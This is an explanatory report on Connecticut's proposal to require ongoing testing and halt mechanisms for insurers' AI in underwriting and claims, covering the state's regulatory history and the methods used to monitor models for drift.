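# Connecticut's proposal for ongoing testing of insurers' AI

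## What Connecticut has proposed

Insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to insure, what to charge and which claims to pay. Connecticut, the legal home of several of the largest American insurers, has proposed that insurers keep testing these systems after launch. Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported on 4 December that insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. The report's listed subjects include the Connecticut Insurance Department ("the Department"), which licenses and supervises insurers in the state.

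Ongoing testing means that an insurer tests a system repeatedly while it is in use, rather than only once before launch. The demand for a halt mechanism matters most for AI agents, which can take actions such as sending a letter or releasing a payment, as well as give advice. In ordinary usage, an agent's action is unauthorized when the insurer has not permitted the system to take it.

As of early December 2026, it is not publicly clear whether the proposal is a bulletin, a regulation or a draft statute, which insurers it covers, how it defines its terms, when comments close, when it would take effect, or how insurers and consumer groups have received it. It seems to be recent, since the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Press Releases* page had no entry on such a proposal up to 12 November.

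Connecticut also announced separate AI rules in September 2026, which are easy to confuse with the December proposal. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reported that those rules concern health coverage that the state sponsors. The two plans involved have more than 270,000 members, according to *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026). The December proposal covers underwriting, which is done by insurers that sell policies on the market.

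### Underwriting and claims handling

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure someone, on what terms and at what price. The insurer has to estimate how likely the applicant is to claim and how large the claim would be. Suppose a home insurer uses a model to calculate a risk score from the age of a house, the owner's past claims and an aerial photograph of the roof. The insurer might automatically approve applicants with low scores, send those with middling scores to a human underwriter and decline the rest. The simplest reason to test such a model more than once is that it can be accurate at launch and wrong two years later, because building costs have risen or storms have become more frequent.

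Claims handling comes later, when a policyholder has suffered a loss or received a treatment and asks the insurer to pay. The insurer must check that the policy was in force and covered the event, and then settle the amount. The best-known example of automation in claims handling involves a Connecticut company, the health insurer Cigna. Government Technology's *Connecticut Bill Would Prohibit Using AI in Patient Care* summarizes an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, which found that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022 with the help of an automated system. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or roughly 100 hours in total.

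Doctors signed those denials, so a rule that applied only where software makes the final decision might not have covered Cigna's system. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account and described the system as simple sorting technology that does not use AI. Insurers could make the same argument about many older tools, so the proposal's reach will depend in large part on how it defines AI.

### Why a state sets the rules

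Most countries regulate insurance nationally, but in the United States this is mainly done by the states. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, a federal law from 1945, leaves the business of insurance to them unless Congress legislates on it specifically. Connecticut's insurance commissioner, Josh Hershman, described the exceptions in Zinnia's *Break Some Dishes* (2026), a podcast interview from July. Congress has legislated on terrorism insurance, flood insurance, and the public health programs Medicare and Medicaid, and has taken over much of the regulation of employers' health coverage through a law called ERISA.

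The ERISA exception greatly narrows the reach of any state rule on claims. Many employers pay their workers' medical bills from their own funds and hire an insurance company only to process the claims. Federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance regulation. An insurance company could therefore use the same software on two patients' claims and have to answer to the Department for only one of them.

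For ordinary policies, an insurer needs a license in each state where it sells and must follow that state's rules. If Connecticut imposed a testing duty, a company with one underwriting model for the whole country would have to either test the model to Connecticut's standard everywhere or maintain a separate version for Connecticut customers. Hershman names The Hartford, Travelers, United and Cigna among the insurers domiciled in Connecticut, so the Department already deals closely with companies that use their systems far beyond the state.

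State regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts common texts and runs joint projects but does not make law. Its members come from 56 jurisdictions, and Hershman says they have different personalities and political leanings. He also repeats an old joke about how slowly the NAIC acts.

A state can adopt an NAIC draft as either a model act or a model bulletin. The state's legislature must pass a model act. Hershman gives the example of cybersecurity, where New York wrote rules for insurers around 2017, the NAIC worked them into a model act, and Connecticut adopted its version in 2019, while other legislatures took years to pass theirs. A model bulletin is quicker because an insurance commissioner can issue it without a legislative vote. The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023, and Connecticut issued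 its own version, Bulletin MC-25, in February 2024. According to JD Supra, Connecticut was the third state to do so, after Alaska and New Hampshire. By July 2026, Hershman counted 25 or 26 states that had adopted the bulletin.

The NAIC has since continued its work on AI with a pilot program for evaluating how insurers use the technology. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the NAIC is now broadening the pilot's scope. Connecticut does not have to wait for the result. Hershman thinks anyone who wants to move quickly should persuade a single state.

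### Statute, regulation or bulletin

How much the proposal would change depends heavily on its legal form.

Connecticut's General Assembly can create new duties, penalties and rights to sue by passing statutes. *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026) describes new state laws on AI workforce development, minors' use of social media and facial recognition, among other things. State senator Saud Anwar also proposed a bill to prohibit health insurers from using AI to determine patient care, according to Government Technology.

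A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under a power the legislature has given it. It binds insurers much as a statute does, but a court can strike it down if the agency exceeds that power. Colorado regulated insurers' AI this way.

A bulletin has less legal force. According to the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Insurance Bulletins* page, bulletins "help clarify certain laws or issues." In a bulletin, the regulator explains how it reads existing law and what it expects to find when it inspects a company. An insurer does not break the law merely by disregarding that explanation. The Department's *Bulletin MC 25* is based partly on the Connecticut Unfair Insurance Practices Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices and sets standards for investigating and settling claims. To penalize an insurer under that act, the Department has to show that the insurer violated the act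 itself.

An insurer might have an AI agent that has no halt mechanism but has so far done nothing wrong. If a regulation required the mechanism, the insurer would be in violation from the first day. Under a bulletin, the missing mechanism would be a sign of poor governance, which an examiner could raise and the Department could hold against the insurer if the agent later issued a batch of wrongful denials. Few insurers would be comfortable with that, since they depend on the Department for their licenses. But a bulletin creates different legal exposure than a regulation, and it gives a compliance officer a different argument for spending money on the problem now.

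The word "proposes" in the headline could refer to either guidance or a regulation, because regulators publish drafts of both. New York, for example, released its guidance on insurers' AI, a circular letter, for public comment before making it final.

If the Department has chosen to issue a regulation, it must follow Connecticut's Uniform Administrative Procedure Act. It first posts a notice and the draft text on the state's online regulations system and allows at least 30 days for comment. It must hold a public hearing if fifteen people ask for one. After considering the comments and making any revisions, the Department sends the regulation to the attorney general, who checks whether it is legally sound. The regulation then goes to the General Assembly's bipartisan Legislative Regulation Review Committee, which can approve it, disapprove it, or send it back for correction. The Department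 can file the regulation with the secretary of the state only after the committee approves it, and the regulation can then take effect.

Insurers and consumer groups would thus have several chances to argue for changes, first before the Department and then before legislators. A bulletin does not have to go through these stages. The commissioner can invite comments on a draft, but he can also sign it without doing so.

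### The commissioner's case for defining "testing"

Hershman has led the Department since December 2025, at first as interim commissioner. He succeeded Andrew Mais, under whom the Department issued Bulletin MC-25, and the state senate has since confirmed him, as Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Senate Confirms Hershman as Insurance Commissioner* (2026) reported. He once ran a life insurance company. He is receptive to AI. His staff use Microsoft's Copilot to search financial examination papers, and he expects AI to drive underwriting at some point, "rightfully so."

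Hershman gave his July interview more than four months before the proposal was reported, so it is evidence of his thinking and not of the proposal's contents. But it suggests why an enthusiast might ask for more testing. He said the NAIC's model bulletin mentions "testing" without explaining what regulators expect. Some insurers have gone ahead anyway. At others, the lawyers and government-relations staff hear that nobody knows what the regulator wants, and they advise the company to wait. Hershman thinks regulators could free those companies to act by spelling out their expectations.

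Following the European Union's approach, he would set the level of caution by how much a use of AI affects the consumer. He wants insurers to experiment freely and "break dishes" with billing systems or internal communications. He wants them to proceed, but slowly, where a system helps approve or deny a claim. He also counts underwriting among the areas where AI affects consumers materially. The December proposal singles out the same two activities.

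Hershman also sketched how a testing regime might work. He calls three or four Connecticut statutes binary, meaning that an insurer either complied or did not. They cover matters such as fair claims handling and illegal discrimination in underwriting. Regulators could use statistical methods to check a model's results for signs that the insurer had breached one of these laws. An odd pattern would not prove a breach, so the Department would ask the insurer for its business justification and consider the test alongside other evidence. He did not expect Connecticut to soon abandon its principles-based approach, in which the regulator sets aims and largely leaves the methods to the company.

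The hesitant insurers in Hershman's account want to know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. But if an unusual test result only leads to a discussion, a company can run every test the Department suggests and still not know whether its explanation will be good enough. A fixed pass mark would give insurers more certainty, but it would also fail some models whose results have a lawful explanation and pass others only because their results fall just within the limit. The Department could reduce the uncertainty without a pass mark by stating which tests it expects, how often insurers should run them, and what kind of justification it has accepted before.

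## What Connecticut already asks of insurers that use AI

The Department has set out what it expects of insurers' data and models three times, in April 2021, April 2022 and February 2024, with each text replacing the one before. In the latest, Bulletin MC-25, the Department expects insurers to test their AI and to retest it "as necessary." The December proposal would tighten this expectation and add a demand for halt mechanisms.

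### Big data, 2021 and 2022

The Connecticut Insurance Department began with the data that insurers feed into their models. In a notice of 14 April 2021, *The Usage of Big Data and Avoidance of Discriminatory Practices*, Commissioner Andrew Mais reminded everyone with a Department license that anti-discrimination laws apply to big data, which includes sources such as social media, shopping records, location tracking and wearable devices. Insurers were responsible even for data from vendors.

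Mais also asserted that the Department could require insurers and vendors to give it access to the data behind any model in an insurer's filings, which set out the company's prices, policy wording and underwriting rules. An appendix listed questions an examiner might ask a data broker, including where the data come from, how often the broker collects them, and whether they include traits such as age, gender and race.

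A month later, the Connecticut Insurance Department addressed AI by name in *CT Insurance Department Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Use in Insurance* (2021), which relied on principles that the NAIC's members had adopted unanimously in 2020. Under these principles, AI in insurance should be fair and ethical, accountable, compliant with the law, transparent and secure. Insurers should also take active steps against proxy discrimination, in which a model relies on a harmless-looking fact that stands in for a protected trait such as race. The Department was already questioning Connecticut-based insurers about the logic of their pricing and underwriting models, partly at their annual meetings, but it did not yet require insurers to sign anything.

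The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Technology and Big Data Use Notice* (2022) changed that. The Department kept most of the earlier text and added an annual data certification, first due on 1 September 2022. According to the law firm Day Pitney, a company officer had to acknowledge that the insurer had an established process for third-party data, would give the Department "all data used to build models or algorithms" on request, and would keep the supporting records. "Regulators need to know how the data is being used," Mais said when the Department announced the notice.

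Many license holders were unsure whether they had to file, since the notice was addressed to all of them. The Department confirmed that all of them had to follow the notice but only insurers domiciled in Connecticut had to certify, according to Locke Lord's *Big Data for Insurers* (2022). Bulletin MC-25 keeps this distinction.

The promise to hand over data was the most demanding part. Retersdorf, Dubin and Privitera (2024), in *What New Conn. Insurance Bulletin Means For Data And AI*, saw it as a possible sign of intent to "delve deep" into insurers' practices, including their use of vendors' models. With the data behind a model, a regulator can try to repeat the insurer's tests instead of relying largely on the insurer's written account of them.

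Both notices also raised the question of how insurers validate their models and govern them "throughout their life cycle," so the idea that a model needs attention after launch has been around in Connecticut for more than five years.

### What Bulletin MC-25 covers

On 26 February 2024, the Department replaced the 2022 notice with Bulletin MC-25, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (Connecticut Insurance Department, 2024). The bulletin is addressed to every insurer licensed in the state, including those legally based elsewhere. It covers the use of AI at every stage, from product design and underwriting to claims and fraud detection.

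The Department defines an "AI System" as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy" and produces outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or content, that influence decisions. The definition is broad, since a home insurer's risk score is a prediction and a suggestion to deny a claim is a recommendation. Cigna has argued that its claims software is not AI. An insurer making that argument under this definition would probably have to show that its tool has no autonomy, because the tool's output plainly influences decisions.

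AI agents fit the definition less well because it covers outputs that influence decisions, whereas an agent can act itself, for example by releasing a payment. Elsewhere in the bulletin, the Department refers to AI that makes or supports "actions and decisions" affecting consumers, so an insurer would have trouble arguing that its agents are exempt. But most of the detailed guidance concerns predictive models, which find patterns in past data. The Department defines generative AI, the technology behind most current agents, and mentions it only once more, in a note on matching the testing to the type of system.

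Model drift is "the decay of a model's performance over time" as the data it is used on diverge from the data it was trained on. A single test before launch would not catch it. Suppose a home insurer's model uses a vendor's ratings of roof condition. If the vendor begins to grade roofs more strictly, a "fair" rating no longer means what it did in the training data, even though no roof has changed. If the insurer starts selling in coastal towns, the ratings keep their meaning, but the model is applied to many houses of a kind that was rare in its training data.

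The bulletin mainly aims to prevent an "Adverse Consumer Outcome," which the Department defines narrowly as a decision that harms a consumer in a way that violates a standard the Department enforces. A model that has drifted might wrongly rate some houses as risky without breaking any law. The Department also expects insurers to look for errors, but an insurer that sets its controls by the likely legal harm to consumers, as the bulletin allows, could decide to check such a model less often.

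### The AIS Program and the board

The Connecticut Insurance Department says all licensed insurers "are expected to develop, implement, and maintain" a written AIS Program. The program should cover every stage of a system's life, including design, validation, monitoring, updates and retirement. It should contain an inventory of the insurer's predictive models and procedures for telling consumers that AI is in use. An insurer can make the program part of its existing risk management and draw on an outside framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

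The insurer decides how strict its controls need to be, using its own assessment of the risk to consumers. The Department lists five considerations:

- the nature of the decision
- the type and degree of potential harm
- how far humans take part in the final decision
- how well the insurer can explain the outcome to the consumer
- how much the insurer relies on outside data and models

A model that declines applicants without human review would need much closer control than one that sorts incoming mail. This flexibility limits the burden on small insurers, but it also lets two companies with the same model test it very differently and both claim to follow the bulletin.

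Senior managers who are accountable to the board or one of its committees should be responsible for the program and for the insurer's AI strategy. The Department does not ask directors to approve individual models or review test results. It suggests that insurers form committees with members from areas such as underwriting, claims, data science and law, and specify who can make decisions and how staff should escalate problems.

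A state statute on corporate governance imposes a firmer duty concerning the board. Insurers must file an annual disclosure of how the board and senior management oversee critical risks. The Department reads this requirement as covering the use of AI in decisions that affect consumers. Board oversight is therefore one of the few AI matters that insurers must already report on in writing even if no examiner asks.

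### "Must," "should" and "encourages"

In MC-25, the Department uses "must" mainly for duties that already exist in law. Insurers must comply with insurance statutes, avoid unfair practices, and not use rates that break the state's rating laws, whatever method produced the rates. They also "must take actions to minimize" the risks of AI, though that passage does not specify the actions. The main new duty it states with "must" is the annual certification for Connecticut-based insurers.

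The Department's wording is one step weaker for the AIS Program itself, which insurers "are expected to" have. It uses "should" for nearly all of the program's contents, including testing. It uses "encourages" only for innovation, meaning the development and use of AI that contributes to safe and stable insurance markets.

Instead of following the "should" provisions, insurers may show that they comply with the law "through alternative means," and the Department states that it does not aim to prescribe specific practices or documents. An insurer without a retesting schedule could argue that some other control serves the same purpose. If the December proposal changed "should" to "must" for testing, it would considerably change that insurer's position, even if the tests stayed the same.

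### Testing, retesting and limits on automation

The Connecticut Insurance Department expects insurers to use tests that identify errors, bias and potential unfair discrimination, and to check whether a system's outputs generalize, meaning that the system works on new cases and not only on those used to build it. Hershman's complaint that the bulletin leaves "testing" unexplained is therefore a little harsh.

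The bulletin includes two examples of how to do this. In the first, the insurer sets aside some data while developing the model, measures the model's performance on them, and later compares the result with performance on real cases. Suppose a model predicts repair costs to within 10% for nine out of ten set-aside cases, but for only seven out of ten claims after launch. The insurer would have good reason to suspect drift or a flaw in the original test. In the second, the insurer compares the model's outputs with expert review. For instance, experienced claims staff could assess a sample of claims themselves and look at where they disagree with the model.

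Hershman is right about what is missing. The Department does not specify how often to test, how many cases to use, which measure of error to apply, or how bad a result has to be before the insurer must act. It also does not require that someone other than the model's developers do the testing, although it does ask insurers to address the independence of decision-makers.

The phrase "retesting as necessary" leaves the timing to the insurer. The sentence also refers to outputs "upon implementation," which an insurer that wants to do the minimum could read as a check around the time of launch. That reading is hard to defend, because elsewhere in the bulletin the Department expects "on-going monitoring," lists model drift as something to assess, and says that examiners may ask for evidence that the insurer evaluated it. Since a model can drift only after it is in use, MC-25 already implies some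 ongoing testing. A clear requirement would mostly affect insurers that have decided retesting is seldom necessary.

MC-25 has no equivalent provision on halting a system. The closest is that insurers should identify "constraints and controls on automation and design" that balance a system's function with its risk. An insurer could satisfy this by capping the payments a claims system can approve at $2,000. The cap limits the damage from each payment, but it doesn't give staff a way to stop the system if it starts sending hundreds of $1,900 payments to the wrong people. The bulletin also mentions escalating problems and retiring systems, but an insurer could have procedures for both and still take days to shut a system down.

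### The annual certification

Connecticut-based insurers must complete the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* every year, and the first was due by 1 September 2024. An officer states either that the insurer uses no AI Systems covered by the bulletin or that its use is "substantially consistent" with the guidance. In the second case, the officer also indicates whether the insurer has an AIS Program, is establishing one, or complies by alternative means, which it must explain in an attachment. The officer also promises that the insurer will provide, on request, the documents described in the bulletin.

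The certification form has no space for test results, a list of models or the date of the last review. It also sets no deadline for insurers that are still establishing a program, so a company could in principle check that box every year. The certification is probably useful mainly because a named officer has to ask colleagues whether the program exists before signing. Insurers based in other states do not have to certify, although the Department expects them to have the same program for their Connecticut business.

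### How MC-25 departs from the NAIC's text

Most of Bulletin MC-25 comes from the NAIC's model bulletin, and the Connecticut Insurance Department (2024) announced that it "aligns" the state with that model. Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024) identifies the annual certification as the main difference. The other changes are references to Connecticut law and small style edits.

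Connecticut therefore shares its open-ended approach to testing with the other states that have adopted the NAIC text. If Connecticut now defines testing on its own, an insurer that operates in several of these states could face different expectations under nearly identical bulletins. The other states might also copy Connecticut's definition, which would save them from writing their own.

In the 2022 certification, insurers promised to give the Department all the data used to build their models. In the new one, they promise information and documents consistent with the new bulletin's section on examinations, which covers matters such as where data came from, how good they are and how the insurer checked them for bias. The new certification no longer explicitly mentions the underlying data, and Day Pitney's lawyers asked whether the bulletin signaled "a softer stance on data." The change followed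 the NAIC's removal of big data from its definitions.

The softening may be smaller than it looks, because insurers should still be prepared to provide any other information the Department considers relevant, and the Department states that nothing in the bulletin limits its power to investigate. It no longer requires an advance promise signed by an officer, but it can still ask for the data. Day Pitney advised insurers to prepare for the Department to continue its earlier approach, while acknowledging that the approach might change. This matters for the December proposal because the regulator can more easily verify that an insurer has met a duty to test if it can obtain the data as well as the insurer's report.

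### The 2026 AI act

In 2024, state legislators also considered S.B. 2, a bill that would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI, including for insurance decisions, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It did not become law. Retersdorf and colleagues pointed out that insurers could have defended themselves by following a risk framework the insurance commissioner designated. They expected MC-25 to be that framework, which would have given the bulletin more legal weight.

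The same lawyers pointed to a 2023 act that requires the state to continually assess its own agencies' AI for unlawful discrimination. They suggested that the Department, facing such scrutiny itself, may have felt compelled to ask something similar of insurers. Their explanation is speculation, but the act did make repeated assessment part of Connecticut law before MC-25.

In May 2026 Governor Ned Lamont signed a much broader law, Public Act 26-15, officially titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety*. Its common name is the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, according to *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Law* (Burns and Pitcher, 2026). Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* lists the law's subjects as automated employment decisions, companion chatbots, the most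 powerful AI models, synthetic content, AI subscriptions and social media, and does not include underwriting or claims among them.

The rules on automated decisions in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) apply to hiring, promotion, discipline and other employment matters. From October 2027, an insurer that uses software to rank candidates for an underwriting job must give them written notice before it decides, but these rules do not require it to notify a homeowner whose application a model has scored. The act's rules on companion chatbots exclude customer-service bots that a business does not market as companions, so they do not cover an ordinary claims chatbot.

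One provision on employment would be a useful model for insurance. When someone brings a discrimination complaint against an employer, the state's human rights commission or a court may consider the employer's anti-bias testing, including its quality, scope, "recency" and results, and how the employer responded. An employer that tested its software once, years ago, would have weaker evidence than one that tests it regularly and fixes what it finds. MC-25 has no comparable statement of how the Department will weigh an insurer's tests.

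The act does give the insurance commissioner one task, which is to advise on a plan for a regulatory sandbox. The sandbox would let companies temporarily test new products under lighter rules. The state's economic development commissioner must consult him and other officials on the plan, and recommendations are due to the governor and legislators by January 2028. If the sandbox goes ahead and admits insurers, Connecticut could ease the rules for experimental AI products at about the same time as it tightens testing for established ones.

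### What the proposal would add

Because the 2026 act does not cover underwriting or claims, and the September rules that Udoma reported apply only to state health plans, MC-25 and the insurance laws behind it are the baseline for the December proposal. The Department might add to the bulletin or replace it, as it replaced the 2022 notice. The table lists only the two requirements that Rodriguez reported for the proposal and marks the other subjects as unconfirmed.

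| Subject | Bulletin MC-25 (2024) | December 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Insurers should validate, test and retest "as necessary"; no set interval or pass mark | Ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims |
| Halting | No halt mechanism; insurers should identify "constraints and controls on automation" | Mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions |
| Vendors | Insurers should assess vendors and their systems, and seek audit and cooperation terms in contracts where appropriate | Unconfirmed |
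| Reporting | Connecticut-based insurers must certify each year; all insurers should be ready to provide documents on request | Unconfirmed |

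## Repeated testing of underwriting models

Insurers build underwriting models from records of past policies and apply them to new applicants. The predictions stay accurate only as long as the new applicants and their risks resemble those in the records, so a model can become less accurate even if no one has made a mistake.

### How a sound model goes wrong

Sometimes the applicants change, as when a home insurer expands into coastal towns, but the model may still rate the new customers correctly. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) points out that a shift in a model's inputs does not always lead to model drift.

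The link between applicants' traits and their losses can also change while the applicants stay the same, which statisticians call concept drift. The model estimates P(y|x), the probability that an applicant makes a claim (y) given what the insurer knows about them (x). If hailstorms become more common, a house with a fifteen-year-old roof might go from a 4% yearly chance of a claim to 6%, but a model built on the older records will keep predicting 4%.

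Concept drift can be sudden, gradual, incremental or recurring, and the pattern affects how to detect it, according to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a research review. A court ruling that widens coverage could raise an insurer's losses suddenly, whereas building costs rise gradually. Burst pipes return every winter, so an insurer should compare January with earlier Januaries before concluding that the model is at fault.

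A vendor can also change part of the model. Some insurers' systems rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that a provider maintains for many customers. It might convert an inspector's description of a house into a list of numbers, which the insurer's own model uses to predict the loss. A new version can assign different numbers to the same description, and the insurer may have to retrain its own model as a result, as *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) explains. If several of the insurer's systems share the foundation model, one update can change both the insurer's prices and its estimates of future claims costs at the same time.

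This problem is easier to catch than the others because the insurer can run the old and new versions on the same applications before adopting the update, without waiting for claims. The paper also recommends a fallback model that uses only structured facts, so that the insurer can keep estimating losses if the vendor's service fails.

Generative AI makes the comparison harder. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) describes exploratory research which found that governance frameworks built for deterministic models have trouble handling generative AI's outputs. A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same input. An insurer that uses a generative model to summarize applications could give it the same application several times, with the facts reworded or reordered, and check whether the final risk estimate changes.

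### Validation, input monitoring and outcome tests

Before launching a model, an insurer validates it on set-aside data, as in Bulletin MC-25's first example. In a fairly demanding version, the insurer builds the model on policies from 2020 to 2023 and checks its predictions for 2024.

Once the model is in use, the insurer monitors its inputs by comparing current applicants with the people in the development data. It can do this every day because it needs only the applications. A large difference means that the validation results may no longer apply, although the predictions could still be accurate. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* similarly distinguishes validation, which measures accuracy against known outcomes, from drift detection, which checks whether a system still behaves consistently with its validated operation.

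To find out whether the predictions are wrong, the insurer needs an outcome test, which compares them with the losses on policies it sold. Outcome tests are the most informative check on a model in use, but they are slow and leave out declined applicants, because the insurer never learns whether those people would have claimed. A model that wrongly rejects owners of wooden houses could therefore do well on every outcome test. One remedy is to accept a small random sample of the applicants just beyond the cut-off and track their claims, though the insurer has to be willing to pay for the bad risks among them.

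### The population stability index

The customary measure for input monitoring comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check models that predict whether borrowers will default. The insurer sorts applicants into bands, such as low, middle and high risk, and calculates

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants the insurer expected in band i, usually the share in the development data, and aᵢ is the actual share now. ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the results for all bands are added together. A band contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount if its share rose or fell, so changes in different bands cannot cancel out.

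*A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) gives the usual rule of thumb for the population stability index, in which a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and a value above 0.25 a substantial change.

A hypothetical home insurer expected 50% of its applicants to fall in the low-risk band, 30% in the middle band and 20% in the high-risk band. A year after launch, the split is 40%, 30% and 30%.

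| Risk band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40 / 0.50) = 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

The total of about 0.06 is below the customary alarm level of 0.1, even though the high-risk band's share of applicants has grown by half, a change many underwriters would want to know about.

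The alarm levels are rules of thumb, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call difficult to justify statistically. But they also see a problem with formal significance tests, because a large company has so many customers that even a trivial change will be statistically significant. One alternative they propose is to report how much the old and new distributions overlap. In the example, the overlap is 90%, a figure a board member could understand without knowing about logarithms.

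Chance also affects the index, especially in small samples. One simulation in *A proposed simulation technique* produced an average index above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated samples had an index below 0.25. An insurer that drew one of those samples would have classed a substantial change as a small one.

Even when an alarm is correct, it doesn't identify the cause of the change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit inquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for marketing purposes, every customer gains an inquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Similarly, a home insurer's index would change if a vendor started rating roofs more strictly, even if the roofs were the same.

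### Actual against expected losses

For outcome tests, insurers can divide the losses that occurred by the losses the model predicted:

A/E = actual losses / expected losses

A ratio of 1 means the model was right on average, and a ratio above 1 means it predicted too little. The insurer can count either claims or dollars. Dollars matter more for its finances, but one burned-down house can distort the ratio for a whole band.

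Suppose the invented insurer sold 10,000 policies, split 40/30/30 across the bands. The model predicted that 240 of the 3,000 high-risk policyholders (8%) would claim, but 300 (10%) did, so the ratio of actual to predicted claims is 300 / 240 = 1.25. If the average claim costs $10,000, the insurer has paid $600,000 more in this band than it planned for.

The stability index could not have revealed this, because its formula does not include claims. The high-risk band's claim rate could have been 8% or 80%, and the index would still be 0.063. The index can also go well above 0.25 while every band's claim rate matches the prediction, for example if the insurer deliberately expands into a riskier region.

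An insurer needs enough policies to trust the ratio. With 3,000 policies, chance alone would typically move the number of claims up or down by about 15, so an excess of 60 is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 300 policies, the same rates give 30 claims against a predicted 24, and chance would produce a result at least that high about one time in eight. Both calculations assume that claims are independent. A hailstorm breaks that assumption by damaging a whole town at once, so home insurers should be more cautious than these calculations alone would warrant.

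The insurer should also calculate the ratio separately for each band. Say the model predicted 80 claims in the low-risk band and 120 in the middle one, but there were actually 40 and 100. Adding the 300 high-risk claims gives 440 actual claims against 440 expected, so the overall ratio is 1 even though the insurer is charging its safest customers too much and its riskiest too little.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) shows that an aggregate measure can miss a fault in a model. It simulates a fraud model that, after retraining, begins to rely on an irrelevant feature correlated with a protected trait. The total cost of the model's bad decisions rose by only 3%, which did not trigger an alarm in the next 200 batches of transactions. A finer measure, which tracked how the model's errors varied across transactions, triggered an alarm after 13 batches. The data were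 synthetic and the authors chose the fault, so the exact delay means little for a real insurer.

### The delay before losses are known

If a bank approves 100 customers with an average 5% chance of default over the next year, it has to wait the full year to see whether about five of them default. Du Pisanie and colleagues use this example to explain that banks monitor inputs because a change in the applicants can give an early warning.

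Insurers often wait longer for complete results. A one-year policy sold in December 2026 runs until December 2027, some customers report damage late, and a disputed injury claim can take years to settle. An insurer would have full results for its 2026 policies in 2028 at the earliest. By then it would have sold policies using the same model for at least another year.

Testing with incomplete data can shorten the wait. Actuaries routinely estimate a year's final losses from the payments so far and the pace at which earlier years' claims developed. But if the insurer changes how it settles claims, the old pace no longer applies, and the estimates systematically mistime future losses. *Supervising the Chain Ladder* (2026) calls this pattern drift and proposes adjusting for it by stretching or compressing the time scale.

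This matters for an insurer that automates both underwriting and claims. Suppose it has usually paid 60% of a year's losses after twelve months, and new claims software raises this to 75%. On $10 million of final losses, it will have paid $7.5 million instead of $6 million. An actuary who still assumes 60% will project final losses of $12.5 million and calculate a ratio of 1.25. The ratio is the same as in the earlier example, but here it results from faster payment rather than a fault in the underwriting model.

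### What insurers report about their testing

The NAIC has surveyed four types of insurer about AI, and Connecticut took part each time. Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026) compare the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*. The surveys mainly covered larger companies, such as auto insurers with more than $75 million in premiums and home insurers with at least $50 million.

| Survey | Year | States | Companies that took part | Using, planning to use or exploring AI |
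|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto | 2021 | 9 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | 2023 | 10 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | 2023 | 14 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | 2025 | 16 | 93 | 84% or 92% |

The two health figures come from different documents. Cole and colleagues give 84%, which the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* describes as the share of companies already applying AI. The higher figure comes from *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, a memo by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner (Humphreys, 2025), and includes companies that were only planning to use AI or exploring it. That probably makes it the better match for the other rows.

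Even so, the rows are not fully comparable. The life and health surveys counted generalized linear models (the statistical formulas insurers have traditionally used for pricing) as AI, but the auto and home surveys did not. More auto and home insurers therefore probably have some kind of predictive model than the table suggests.

Cole and colleagues report that 31% of auto insurers and 62% of home insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for underwriting. They put life insurers at 75%, which cannot be right on the same definition, because only 58% of life insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for any purpose. The auto figure is also five years old. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Moody's found two-thirds of insurers and brokers had AI in production across core operations.

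Only the health survey asked several questions about testing. Of the 84 companies that answered, 64 (76%) said they test for model drift. Seventy percent said they test their modeling data for bias, 75% said they test outcomes for bias, and 70% said they audit their models. Humphreys reports 63 yes and 25 no answers for drift. Those add up to 88 companies, while the answers to the other questions add up to 84, so the staff report's count looks more reliable.

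The companies reported these practices themselves. The states had agreed not to use the answers to judge compliance with the law, which removed one reason to exaggerate. Some of the 20 companies that do not test for drift may not have had a model in use yet.

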